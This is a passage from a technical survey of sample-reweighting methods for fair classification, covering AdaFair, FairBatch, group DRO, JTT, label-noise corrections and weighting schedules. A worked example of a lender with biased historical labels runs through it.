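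Much of this difference comes from how AdaFair chooses the number of learners to keep. It minimises the sum of the gaps and the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates on positive and negative examples. When positives are rare, a classifier that refuses nearly everyone can have a low ordinary error rate, but its balanced error rate is close to one half. On the bank data, switching from the ordinary to the balanced rate raised the true positive rates by 56 points and lowered the true negative rates by 8 or 9. Lenders using other methods can guard against refusing nearly everyone by checking each group's true positive and true negative rates as well as the gap.

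Iosifidis and Ntoutsi don't prove that the gap will close. Their formula also has its sign reversed. It subtracts the protected group's error rate from the other group's and gives the protected group extra weight when the result is positive, which is when that group has the lower error rate. Their intention is clear from the text, but a developer who copied the formula exactly would widen the gap.

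AdaFair aims at equalized odds, so it has the same trouble with the lender's records as other methods with that goal. Once the ensemble approves B's promising half, the gap in recorded false positive rates gives B's misclassified negative examples a factor of 1.3, although most of those applicants are creditworthy. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022), a follow-up, extends the method to demographic parity and equal opportunity, which avoid this particular problem.

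### FairBatch

Retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of computation. Such models usually learn from small random batches of examples. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) leaves the loss and the data unchanged and adjusts how often each group appears in the batches. This has the same average effect as reweighting, and the developer can adjust each group's share after every epoch (one pass through the data) of a single training run.

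For equal opportunity, the method keeps the total share of positive examples fixed and divides it between the groups. After each epoch it compares the groups' losses on their positive examples and moves a fixed amount α from the group with the lower loss to the group with the higher one. In symbols, if f is the loss of the group with share λ and g is the other group's loss,

new λ = old λ − α · sign(g − f)

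The sign function is 1, 0 or −1, so the size of the gap doesn't affect the size of the step. Here λ is a share of the batch, not a multiplier as elsewhere. This formula is correct, but the paper's next sentence states the direction backwards.

The lender's positive examples make up 44% of its data, with 40% from A and 4% from B. The classifier approves B's promising half once positive examples from B count 1.78 times as much, which raises their share above 7.1%. With α at half a percentage point, the share passes that level after seven epochs if the model adapts fully to the new shares each time. The true positive rates on the records are then 90% in both groups, so the shares stop moving.

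Roh and colleagues prove that the share moves steadily towards the best value and ends within α of it. The proof covers one gap at a time and requires a well-behaved loss, such as that of logistic regression, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Equalized odds and demographic parity involve two shares. For these, the method adjusts the share with the larger gap, with no such guarantee.

The table shows test results for logistic regression, averaged over ten runs. The groups are men and women, and the gap is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

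| Dataset and measure | No correction: accuracy, gap | FairBatch: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 68.1%, 0.239 | 68.1%, 0.022 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 84.5%, 0.054 | 84.4%, 0.011 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 68.1%, 0.192 | 68.1%, 0.036 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 84.5%, 0.125 | 82.3%, 0.010 |
| Synthetic data, demographic parity | 88.5%, 0.257 | 79.4%, 0.040 |

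Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights widened the equal opportunity gap on Adult from 0.054 to 0.134. Jiang and Nachum's loop did as well as FairBatch on Adult. On the synthetic data, the two had about the same demographic parity gap, but the loop needed 16,000 epochs and FairBatch needed 450. FairBatch was 22 to 96 times as fast as AdaFair.

Roh and colleagues also used FairBatch to fine-tune two image classifiers on photographs of faces. With race as the group, ResNet18 still predicted gender with 89% accuracy under FairBatch, whereas cutting every group down to the size of the smallest lowered accuracy to 59%. For predicting age, FairBatch reduced the equalized odds gap only from 0.311 to 0.220.

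They acknowledge that the method can help with biased labels only in some cases, for instance by making two groups' prediction rates similar, and that it can't replace missing data. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses a related two-level design, in which an outer procedure learns the group weights while an inner one trains the model.

### Balanced weights and unbalanced decisions

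In each round of boosting, Asiaee and Aryan's method, FairProj, takes the weights that AdaBoost would use and finds the closest set, measured by KL divergence, that meets a limit on imbalance between the groups. For equal opportunity, the total weight of the positive examples in the two groups may differ by at most ε. FairProj trains the next learner on these balanced weights but calculates that learner's vote with the original ones, whereas AdaBoost uses one set for both.

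The limit applies to the training weights, and Asiaee and Aryan state that it is a surrogate for fair predictions, not a guarantee of them. In the lender's first round, setting ε to 0.25 makes each positive example in B weigh 1.42 times as much as a negative one. In the promising half of B, the positive examples then have a total weight of 51 against 64 for the negative ones, so the learner refuses everyone in B even though the weights meet the limit. With ε at 0.10 the factor is 2.29, and the learner approves the promising half.

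Even perfect balance isn't always enough. In the earlier variant where B's features are less informative, perfect balance gives B's positive labels a factor of 3.16, just below the 3.17 needed for the classifier to approve the promising half.

Keeping the original weights for the votes lets Asiaee and Aryan put a price on the correction. A learner's edge γ is the amount by which its error rate is below one half. Boosting works because many small edges add up. If a learner has edge γ on the balanced weights, its edge on the original weights is at least γ − δ, where

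δ = √(KL divergence between the two sets of weights / 2)

If γ is larger than δ in every round, the training error is at most exp(−2 Σ (γ − δ)²). Tighter balance between the groups raises δ, which loosens this bound.

On Adult, setting ε to 0.25 ended training after 10 rounds instead of 100. By then, a learner trained on the balanced weights did no better than chance on the original weights.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Rounds |
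|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, AdaBoost | 85.4% | 0.185 | 100 |
| Adult, fixed weights | 85.3% | 0.115 | 100 |
| Adult, FairProj with ε = 0.25 | 81.1% | 0.043 | 10 |
| Adult, FairProj with ε = 0.10 | 80.4% | 0.029 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS, AdaBoost | 66.9% | 0.188 | 100 |
| COMPAS, FairProj with ε = 0.25 | 66.9% | 0.188 | 100 |
| COMPAS, FairProj with ε = 0.10 | 66.0% | 0.169 | 17.3 |

On COMPAS, the weights were already balanced enough to meet the looser limit, so the method changed nothing and the gap stayed at 0.188. A developer who checked only the weights would have concluded that no correction was needed.

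The theorem is of little use on the Adult dataset. With ε at 0.25, the average edge was 0.133 on the balanced weights and 0.131 on the original ones, but the average δ was 0.326, so the condition that γ exceeds δ fails on average. The actual loss of edge was far smaller than the theorem allows. The number of rounds before training stops is probably a better guide to how much balancing impairs training.

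### Weights from influence functions

The methods so far give everyone with the same group and label the same fairness adjustment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, adjust individual examples, using influence functions to estimate how each one affects each group. They train an ordinary model and then compute, for training example z and group a,

influence of z on a = (sum of the loss gradients of a's members) · H⁻¹ · (loss gradient of z)

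A gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's settings would raise a loss, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the average loss curves. The result estimates how much the group's total loss would change if z were removed. An example is a candidate for less weight if removing it would help the disadvantaged group more than the other group. One variant gives the same weight, between 0 and 1, to all examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other. The more successful variant, Diverse, gives each candidate its own weight, found by a linear program that limits the loss of accuracy. The developer then retrains once instead of in a long loop.

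Yang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. With logistic regression, the Diverse variant cut the gap in approval rates by 54% on average, the gap in false positive rates by 82%, and the equalized odds and error rate gaps by 61% each. Accuracy fell on only two datasets, by at most about one percentage point. With a small neural network, they computed influence for the last layer only. The approval gap on COMPAS fell from 0.160 to 0.084 and accuracy from 62.0% to 61.7%, but on Adult the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.173. Simple weights based on group and label reduced the COMPAS gap further, to 0.037, but accuracy was lower, at 59.2%.

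The method would not help the lender. A classifier flexible enough to fit each of the four sets separately already has the lowest possible loss on B's recorded labels, so the gradients of B's members add up to zero, and so do A's. Every influence is therefore zero, no example loses weight, and the classifier still refuses all of B. Influence weights can help when a model is too simple to fit both groups and fits the larger one at the smaller one's expense, but they can't detect bias that the model has fitted perfectly.

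### Which targets depend on the labels

Demographic parity uses only predictions, so wrong labels can't distort the measurement. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that a classifier with equal approval rates on mislabelled data also has them on correctly labelled data. The developer still has to decide whether equal approval rates are the right target.

Error rates are more easily distorted, and the direction of the labeling mistakes determines which ones stay accurate. The same paper analyses a case in which some of a group's positive labels are wrong. In that case, false positive rates that are equal on the recorded labels are also equal on the true labels, but the same doesn't hold for true positive rates. The lender's officers made the opposite mistake, so B's recorded true positive rate is reliable and its false positive rate isn't. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent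 Label Noise* (2020) shows that equalized odds on the records ensures equal true positive rates on the true labels if labels are wrong equally often in every group, a condition that historical bias usually violates.

| Method | What it measures | What it updates | What it guarantees | Does the target use recorded labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | Each group's distance from the overall rate | Multipliers, which set example weights and sometimes switch labels | Near-lowest error within the constraints, for a random mixture of classifiers | Not for demographic parity; yes for equal opportunity and equalized odds |
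| AdaFair (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi) | Gaps in the ensemble's false negative and false positive rates | Weights of misclassified examples in the group that is behind | None for fairness | Yes |
| FairBatch (Roh and colleagues) | Difference between the groups' losses | Each group's share of the training batches | A share within one step of the best, for one gap and a well-behaved loss | Yes, for equal opportunity and equalized odds |
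| FairProj (Asiaee and Aryan) | Imbalance in the total weight of the groups' examples | Weights used to train the next learner | Balanced weights, and a limit on training error if the edge exceeds the cost; nothing about fair predictions | Yes for equal opportunity; the demographic parity version balances groups without labels |
| IFFair (Yang and colleagues) | Each example's estimated effect on each group's loss | Individual weights, only downwards, once | None for the retrained model | Yes |

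## Weights that follow the model's errors, and how wrong labels mislead them

The methods in the previous section raise a group's weight when a fairness gap opens. Other methods raise the weight of examples the model gets wrong, assuming that it was poorly trained for those people. This assumption is reasonable when a group is small or when the model relies on a shortcut that fails for some people. It does not hold when the recorded label is wrong, because a classifier that judges the person correctly is then counted as making an error.

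### Raising the weight of the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest, not the average over everyone:

minimize over classifiers: the largest, over groups g, of (average loss in group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient way to do this. Each group g has a share q of the total weight, and training repeats three steps:

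1. Draw an example, note its group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's share by exp(η × loss), where η is the step size, and rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to its group's share.

The shares move gradually towards groups with high loss. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable.

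Group DRO can do more than fixed weights, but only for some models. When the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, some fixed set of weights always makes the group DRO classifier optimal, so the procedure is a way of finding those weights. For neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample in which no fixed weights do this.

Their experiments use datasets that let a network rely on shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and only 56 against land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has few blond men, so a network that predicts hair colour can rely on gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The groups are combinations of the shortcut and the label, such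 as waterbirds on land.

On MultiNLI, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.4% to 77.7%, while weighting groups in inverse proportion to their size lowered it to 64.8%. The fixed weights gave one rare group too much influence at the expense of the others. Group DRO's gains in large networks depended on strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

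Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels can be imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the original group with the lowest accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used the right groups and 37.8% under ordinary training.

### Finding hard examples without group labels

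A lender that can't record which group its applicants belong to needs another way to decide which applicants' examples to give more weight. Each method below is based on a different assumption about why an example is hard to classify.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat high loss as a sign that an example belongs to a neglected minority. They designed their method for services whose dissatisfied users leave. It minimizes the average of

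(loss − η)² for examples whose loss is above η, and 0 for the rest

Here η is a threshold that the developer sets or finds by search. The method ignores examples whose loss is below η and squares the excess loss of the others. A closely related quantity is the highest average loss over all populations within a certain distance of the training data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this quantity is at least as large as the loss of any group above a chosen minimum size. Distance is measured by chi-squared divergence, and the maximum distance for a minimum share α is (1/α − 1)², which is 16 when α is one fifth. Reducing this quantity therefore lowers an upper bound on every such group's loss, although the bound can be loose.

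Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, assume instead that a disadvantaged group's errors cluster in a region that a simple model can recognize from the features and labels. Isolated errors are more likely to be noise. Their method, ARL, trains two models in turn. The learner predicts the label. The adversary looks at each person's features and label and outputs a number f between 0 and 1, which becomes the weight

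weight = 1 + n · f / Σf

where n is the number of examples. The adversary tries to make the learner's weighted loss large and the learner tries to make it small. A linear adversary worked best on their small datasets because it couldn't single out individual outliers.

Their results are given as AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On Adult, ARL raised the worst-off group's AUC from 0.867 with ordinary training to 0.881, and the smallest group's from 0.875 to 0.942. It also did better than ordinary training on records of law students. On COMPAS, the worst-off group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons, that the other features in COMPAS are poor predictors of race and that its labels are known to be unreliable. A method that reduced the gap in false positive rates did worse than ARL for the worst-off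 group on Adult and COMPAS, so closing a gap between groups and helping the worst-off group can be different aims.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model in which each of those examples counts λ times. The assumption is that a model stopped early has learned little besides the shortcuts, so its errors come from groups for which the shortcuts fail.

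The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The second method, CVaR, minimizes the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and reselects those examples at every step. CivilComments is a set of online comments, and models trained on it tend to associate mentions of some demographic groups with toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels |
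|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, with average accuracy 4.2 points below the best method's. It identifies the worst group imprecisely. Only 2% to 19% of the examples it weighted up came from that group, although they included between 67% and 97% of the group's members. Some of the gain comes from giving rare labels more weight, since balancing the labels alone matched group DRO on CivilComments.

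JTT still needs group labels on a validation set, a separate sample for choosing settings such as λ. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. But the validation set can be small, as on Waterbirds, where 119 labelled examples were enough.

By 2022, group DRO had become a standard baseline. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) reports that group DRO can overfit small groups. It also reports that training a network's features and its final layer on separate parts of the data generally worked as well as or better than group DRO and JTT.

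### Why the worst-group target refuses everyone in B

Benchmarks such as Waterbirds have mostly reliable labels. The lender's labels for B are biased, so lowering the measured error on B can lead away from the correct classifier, which approves the promising half of each group. That classifier disagrees with 68 of B's 200 recorded labels, 54 of which the officers got wrong. Measured against the records, its error rate is 10% for A and 34% for B. Refusing everyone in B disagrees with only 40 of the labels, an error rate of 20%.

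| Classifier | Recorded error, A | Recorded error, B | True error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the promising half of each group | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| Approves A's promising half, refuses all of B | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The classifier with the lowest worst-group error on the records therefore refuses all of B. Group DRO gives B more weight because B's loss is higher, but this doesn't change the result. With a step size of 1, B's share of the weight would rise from 50% to about 70% after ten updates of each group. The extra weight applies equally to B's positive and negative labels, so the 64 negatives in B's promising half still outweigh the 36 positives.

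The outcome depends on how the lender defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues use combinations of attribute and label, which gives the lender four groups, such as "B, recorded as creditworthy". A classifier that refuses everyone in B has a 100% error rate in that group. The correct classifier's worst error rate is 40%, among people in B recorded as not creditworthy. Group DRO would therefore make each positive label in B count about 3.8 times as much as a negative one, which is enough for the classifier to approve the promising half of B. If the officers' labels were accurate, the same choice would lead to the 64 bad loans described in the accurate-label case.

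Methods that use only the size of each loss can't approve B's promising half if the model can tell these applicants apart from everyone else. Suppose such a method gave them all a score of 0.7. The 64 people with negative labels would have the larger loss and the 36 with positive labels the smaller. Changing the score to 0.3 would swap the two losses, so only 36 people would have the larger one, and any total that rises with each person's loss would be no higher than before. With η at 0.5, Hashimoto and colleagues' method would raise the score from 0.36 to about 0.48, just short of approval.

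### When the weights deepen the bias

So far, the weights have failed to correct the classifier but have not made it worse. They do make it worse when members of A and B share features. Suppose 50 of B's promising applicants have exactly the same features as 50 of A's, and 45 in each group are actually creditworthy. The records mark all 45 of A's as creditworthy but only 18 of B's, so the 100 applicants have 63 positive labels and 37 negative ones. Ordinary training approves all 100, because A's correct labels outnumber B's wrong ones.

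If group DRO starts with equal shares for A and B, each member of B counts four times as much as a member of A, because A has four times as many people. The positive labels then have a total weight of 45 + 72 = 117 and the negative labels 5 + 128 = 133, so the classifier now refuses the whole set, including 90 creditworthy people. The worst-group error on the records falls from 27% to 20%, so a lender watching that number would see progress.

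JTT has the same effect on this set, but the opposite effect on the original example. There the first model refuses all of B, so in B's promising half it misclassifies the 36 examples labelled positive, and all of those labels are correct. Counting misclassified examples between 1.8 and 9 times undoes the bias and gives the lender the right classifier. In the mixed set, the first model misclassifies the 37 examples labelled negative, and 27 of those labels are wrong.

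| | B's promising half, original example | Mixed set of 50 from A and 50 from B |
|---|---|---|
| First model's decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Examples it misclassifies | 36 positive labels, none of them wrong | 37 negative labels, 27 of them wrong |
| Result of doubling their weight | Approve | Refuse |
| Result of dropping them | Refuse | Approve |

Giving more weight to the examples the model gets wrong helps if the model has learned the officers' bias, but does harm if it hasn't. The records alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

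Choosing λ on a validation set doesn't solve the problem if the same officers labelled that set. With A and B as the groups, the lender would find a worst-group error of 20% without extra weight and 34% with it, so it would turn the correction off. With correct validation labels, it would find 50% without extra weight and 10% with it.

Repeating the procedure can also undo the correction. Once the second model approves B's promising half, its errors there are the 64 negative labels, so a lender who collected the errors again would raise the weight of those labels and go back to refusing that half. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on Waterbirds, though wrong labels were not the problem there. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the list of errors every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

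Boosting has a related weakness, which methods built on it, such as AdaFair, may inherit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) notes that AdaBoost is very sensitive to wrong labels. It cites a proof by Long and Servedio that boosting methods that minimize a convex function of the errors cope badly even when the wrong labels are random.

### Experiments with wrong labels

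*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested the problem directly on 5,049 COMPAS training records. It trained a small neural network in the ordinary way and with two robust methods, CVaR and a chi-squared loss of the kind Hashimoto and colleagues use. Both robust methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

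The researchers then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. The robust methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got slightly worse and the robust methods got much worse. This is good evidence that a small number of badly fitted examples causes the robust methods' problems, but weaker evidence that those examples had wrong labels, since the procedure removes badly fitted examples whether or not their labels are wrong.

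Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the Adult dataset and measured AUC for women on unaltered test data. ARL and the chi-squared method performed about equally well while fewer than 20% of labels were wrong, but the chi-squared method, which had been set for 20%, deteriorated sharply above that level. Both methods were sensitive to wrong labels because neither can distinguish them from the model's own errors.

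Random flips are a milder test than the lender's problem, in which all the errors fall on one group and go in one direction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* examines errors that differ between groups, but it studies fairness constraints, not error-driven weights. In one of its examples, group A has 400 members with correct labels and group B has 600 members, a quarter of them mislabelled. The features divide both groups into the same four sets, and a single classifier has to serve both groups.

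Without a constraint, that classifier is right about everyone in A and 83% of B. When true positive rates must be equal on the recorded labels, the best classifier has a recorded rate of 50% in both groups, so it looks fair. Against the true labels, its rate is 50% for A and 67% for B. It is now right about only half of A and still 83% of B, so B has gained nothing. The paper also reports that, on real datasets, enforcing equal opportunity without allowing for such label errors can produce classifiers that cannot tell positives from negatives.

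### Dropping the hardest examples

The most direct remedy is to treat the examples the model fits worst as mistakes. Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, sorts each training batch by loss, discards the top fraction ε, and applies the robust loss to the rest. The developer has to choose ε, which should be at least the true share of bad examples. On COMPAS, DORO was more accurate and more stable than the robust methods without the filter.

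*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that *DORO*'s training algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from data with outliers.

The method in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2024) drops hard examples without the robust loss. In each round, it gives zero weight to any example whose loss exceeds the smallest loss by more than a threshold γ, and moves that weight to the examples with the smallest loss. A developer who has an estimate of the share of wrong labels can set γ to drop that share of the examples. The main experiments use errors spread evenly over the data.

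On the lender's data, this remedy removes correct labels and keeps the wrong ones, because the starting classifier refuses everyone in B and its predictions therefore match every wrong label. Wrong labels make up 6% of the data, or 60 people. The 60 examples with the highest loss are the 4 positive labels in B's unpromising half and 56 labels in A. Dropping 12% would remove all 40 of B's positive labels. Chen and colleagues' rule would then move the weight of the dropped examples to the 96 negative labels in B's unpromising half, which have the smallest loss, so each would count 2.25 times.

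Hashimoto and colleagues had already observed that corrupted examples with high loss can look just like a minority group, and left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues regard DORO as a method that can do both, but that seems too strong for historical bias, because a filter based on loss can't separate a wrong label from a rare but correct one. Hashimoto and colleagues call their own approach unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, since the minorities it finds may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

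### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can correct the loss without judging which ones are wrong. Natarajan and colleagues build a substitute loss whose average over the possible recorded labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. In B, the officers recorded 60% of creditworthy people as not creditworthy and made no errors in the other direction. Write L₊ for the loss if the label is positive and L₋ for the loss if it is negative. A recorded negative keeps the loss L₋. For a recorded positive, the substitute has to satisfy

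0.4 × substitute + 0.6 × L₋ = L₊

so the substitute is 2.5·L₊ − 1.5·L₋. Each positive label in B counts as two and a half positive labels and also cancels one and a half negative ones. In B's promising half, the 36 positive labels become 90, and the 64 negative ones fall to 64 − 54 = 10. In the unpromising half, the 4 and 96 become 10 and 90. These are exactly the true numbers, whereas no single weight on B's positive labels can restore both halves.

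Natarajan and colleagues also prove that simple weights on positive and negative labels are enough if the aim is only to get decisions right, because wrong labels of this kind only move the cut-off. In B, a true chance of 50% corresponds to a recorded chance of 20%, so positive labels need four times the weight of negative ones, the same factor Blum and Stangl's formula gives.

Both corrections depend on the error rate. The earlier check of 40 files gave a range of about 36 to 84 wrong labels, or an error rate of 47% to 68%. The classifier makes the right decisions at both ends of that range. The estimated probabilities are less reliable, since at 68% the corrected number of negative labels in the promising half falls below zero. If the labels were accurate but the lender assumed a 60% error rate, the corrected loss would produce an estimate of 90% for the promising half's chance of repaying,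 when the true chance is 36%.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* extends the correction to groups with different label error rates and applies it to both the loss and the fairness constraint. One version assumes these rates are known, and the other does not. The paper reports that both versions improved accuracy and fairness when the rates differed between groups.

### A few trusted labels, or none

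A small set of correct labels can guide the weights directly. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Ren and others that uses an error-free validation set to learn a weight for each training example. Chen's group objects that such a set is almost impossible to obtain, and that anyone who could obtain one could clean all the data. That objection is weaker for the lender, since the recheck of 40 of B's files described earlier could already show that refusing all of B is a mistake.

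Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, do without trusted labels. Their method, LiLAW, compares the probability s that the model gives to the recorded label with the highest probability m that it gives to any label. An example is easy if the two are equal and high, hard if m is high and s is low, and moderate in between. Three learned numbers, α, β and δ, determine the weight:

weight = σ(α·s − m) + σ(m − β·s) + exp(−(δ·s − m)²/2)

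Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The three terms mainly govern easy, hard and moderate examples, in that order. After each training batch, the method adjusts the three numbers to reduce the loss on a validation batch, which may also contain wrong labels. It therefore doesn't fix in advance whether hard examples should count more or less. Moturu and colleagues report higher accuracy on image datasets with many kinds of label error, especially when errors were frequent, and better fairness on Adult.

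Their theoretical analysis assumes that an example is more likely to have its correct label than any particular wrong one. That assumption fails in the lender's records for B's creditworthy applicants, 60% of whom have the wrong label. Validation labels from the same officers would also favor weights that reproduce the officers' decisions.

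## Choosing step size, limits and stopping point

Besides a rule for computing weights, the developer has to choose a weighting schedule, which sets the starting weights, how far they move in each round, how large they may become and when to stop. A poor schedule can give bad results even when the rule is sound. This is easy to see in the lender's data because the loop of Jiang and Nachum adjusts only one number there, the multiplier λ for group B. A positive label in B counts e^λ times as much as a negative one.

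### Step size and oscillation

Any λ between 0.58 and 3.18 gives the lender the right classifier. Below 0.58, positive labels in B have less than 1.78 times the weight of negative ones, and the classifier refuses the promising half. Above 3.18, they have more than 24 times the weight, and the classifier also approves the unpromising half, where 90 of the 100 applicants are not creditworthy. Each update changes λ by the step size times the gap, which is 0.4 after the first training.

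| Step size | λ after each update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 ... | Still refuses all of B after 100 updates |
| 0.1 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 ... | Approves B's promising half after 15 updates |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8 | Approves it after 2 updates |
| 5 | 2 | Approves it after 1 update |
| 10 | 4, 0, 4, 0 ... | Alternates between approving and refusing all of B |

With a step size of 10, the first update takes λ to 4 and the classifier approves everyone in B. The overall approval rate is 60%, so the gap is the same size as before but has the opposite sign. The next update returns λ to 0, and the loop repeats these two updates forever. If the lender stopped after 99 updates, it would approve all of B, and if it stopped after 100, it would be back at the uncorrected classifier.

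The largest workable step size depends on the data. In the variant of the example where B's features are less informative, λ has to lie between 1.15 and 1.66, and a step size of 2.2 already makes it alternate between 0.88 and 1.76. The lender doesn't know the range in advance, but it can recognise a cycle because the gap changes sign in every round. With many kinds of applicants instead of four, approval rates change more gradually as λ moves, so the swings are usually smaller.

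Starting near the final λ also helps. Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights correspond to a λ of 1.15, so a lender that started there would find no gap to correct.

Another remedy is to shrink the step size as the loop goes on. If the step size is 10 divided by the number of the update, λ goes to 4 and then to 2, where the gap closes and λ stops changing. But λ can stall if the step size shrinks too quickly. With a step size of 0.1 divided by the number of the update, λ would need about a million updates to reach 0.58. If the step size started at 0.5 and halved after every update, λ could never get past 0.4. Halving the step size only when the gap changes sign is safer, because the step size then stays the same until λ overshoots.

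### Averaging over rounds

A developer can also keep a large step and average the classifiers over the rounds. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for their fairness game covers a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, not the last one alone. If the loop swings back and forth, the last classifier may be at one extreme, while the average lies between the two.

For the lender, an equal mixture of the two classifiers in the cycle satisfies demographic parity only by giving everyone in B a 50% chance of a loan, as in the fairness game. Judged against true qualifications, the mixture is right for 82% of applicants, the same as each classifier alone. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which one classifier refuses everyone in one group and approves everyone in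 the other, and a second does the reverse. Each has the largest possible gap in approval rates, but using each half the time removes the gap.

Averaging the multipliers works better here. The average λ is 2, and a classifier trained once with that value approves the promising half of each group and is right for 90% of applicants. Averaging also has a limit, because the average exceeds 3.18 when the step size is above about 16.

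### How strong the weights should be

The loop returns one value of λ, but the developer can learn more by trying a range of values around it. The table shows such a range for the lender.

| λ | B's approval rate minus A's | Error on the records | True error, if B's labels are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.58 | −50 points | 12.0% | 18% |
| 0.58 to 3.18 | 0 | 14.8% | 10% |
| Above 3.18 | +50 points | 24.0% | 18% |

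Jiang and Nachum ran such a sweep on real data. They scaled all the multipliers their loop had found by the same number x and trained a new classifier for each x, from x = 0 (no weights) through x = 1 (the fitted weights) to larger values. On the Adult census dataset, the error was lowest at x = 0 and the demographic parity gap was smallest at x = 1. The gap widened again when x was greater than 1.

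A developer can plot the error against the gap and pick a point on this fairness–accuracy curve instead of using the loop's final result. Narrowing the gap increased the error by very different amounts across datasets. On the bank marketing data, the fitted weights cut the gap from 0.035 to 0.006 and raised the error by 0.2 percentage points. On the German credit data, the gap fell from 0.077 to 0.014 and the error rose by 0.3 points. On Communities, the dataset about local crime rates, the error rose by 18 points.

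The curve's errors are measured on the same records that may be biased, so some of the apparent increase in error may come from correcting that bias, as it does for the lender. Multiplying every λ by the same x also explores only one line through the possible weights. Adult has four protected groups in these experiments, and a different balance between their multipliers might close the gap with a smaller increase in error.

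The effect of a correction doesn't always change smoothly with its strength either. Asiaee and Aryan's boosting method sets the strength through ε, the largest imbalance allowed in the training weights. On Adult, an ε of 0.40 changed nothing. At 0.25, boosting stopped early and accuracy fell by about four points, and at 0.15 it fell by only one point more. Most of the effect appears between 0.40 and 0.25, a range that a developer who tried only these three values would not have tested.

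### Effective sample size and clipping

Strong weights make the classifier depend on fewer people. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one. If all the weights are equal, it is the actual number of examples. Kamiran and Calders' weights are 2.2 for B's 40 positive labels and 0.7 for its 160 negative ones. These weights add up to 200 and their squares to 272, so the effective sample size is 200² / 272 = 147.

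| Weight of a positive label in B, relative to a negative one | Effective sample size of B's 200 examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (no weights) | 200 |
| 2.23 (where Jiang and Nachum's loop settles) | 173 |
| 3.14 (Kamiran and Calders) | 147 |
| 4 (Blum and Stangl) | 128 |
| 24 (upper end of the range that works) | 54 |

At a ratio of 24, averages over B are about twice as uncertain as they would be without weights. However large the ratio becomes, B's effective sample size can't fall below 40, because B has 40 positive labels that share the weight equally. In a smaller group it can fall much further. If a group had 50 members and only one positive label, and the lender weighted it to match the overall positive share of 44%, that label would get a weight of 22 and the group's effective sample size would be 5. A single mistaken label could then decide how the classifier treats everyone in the group.

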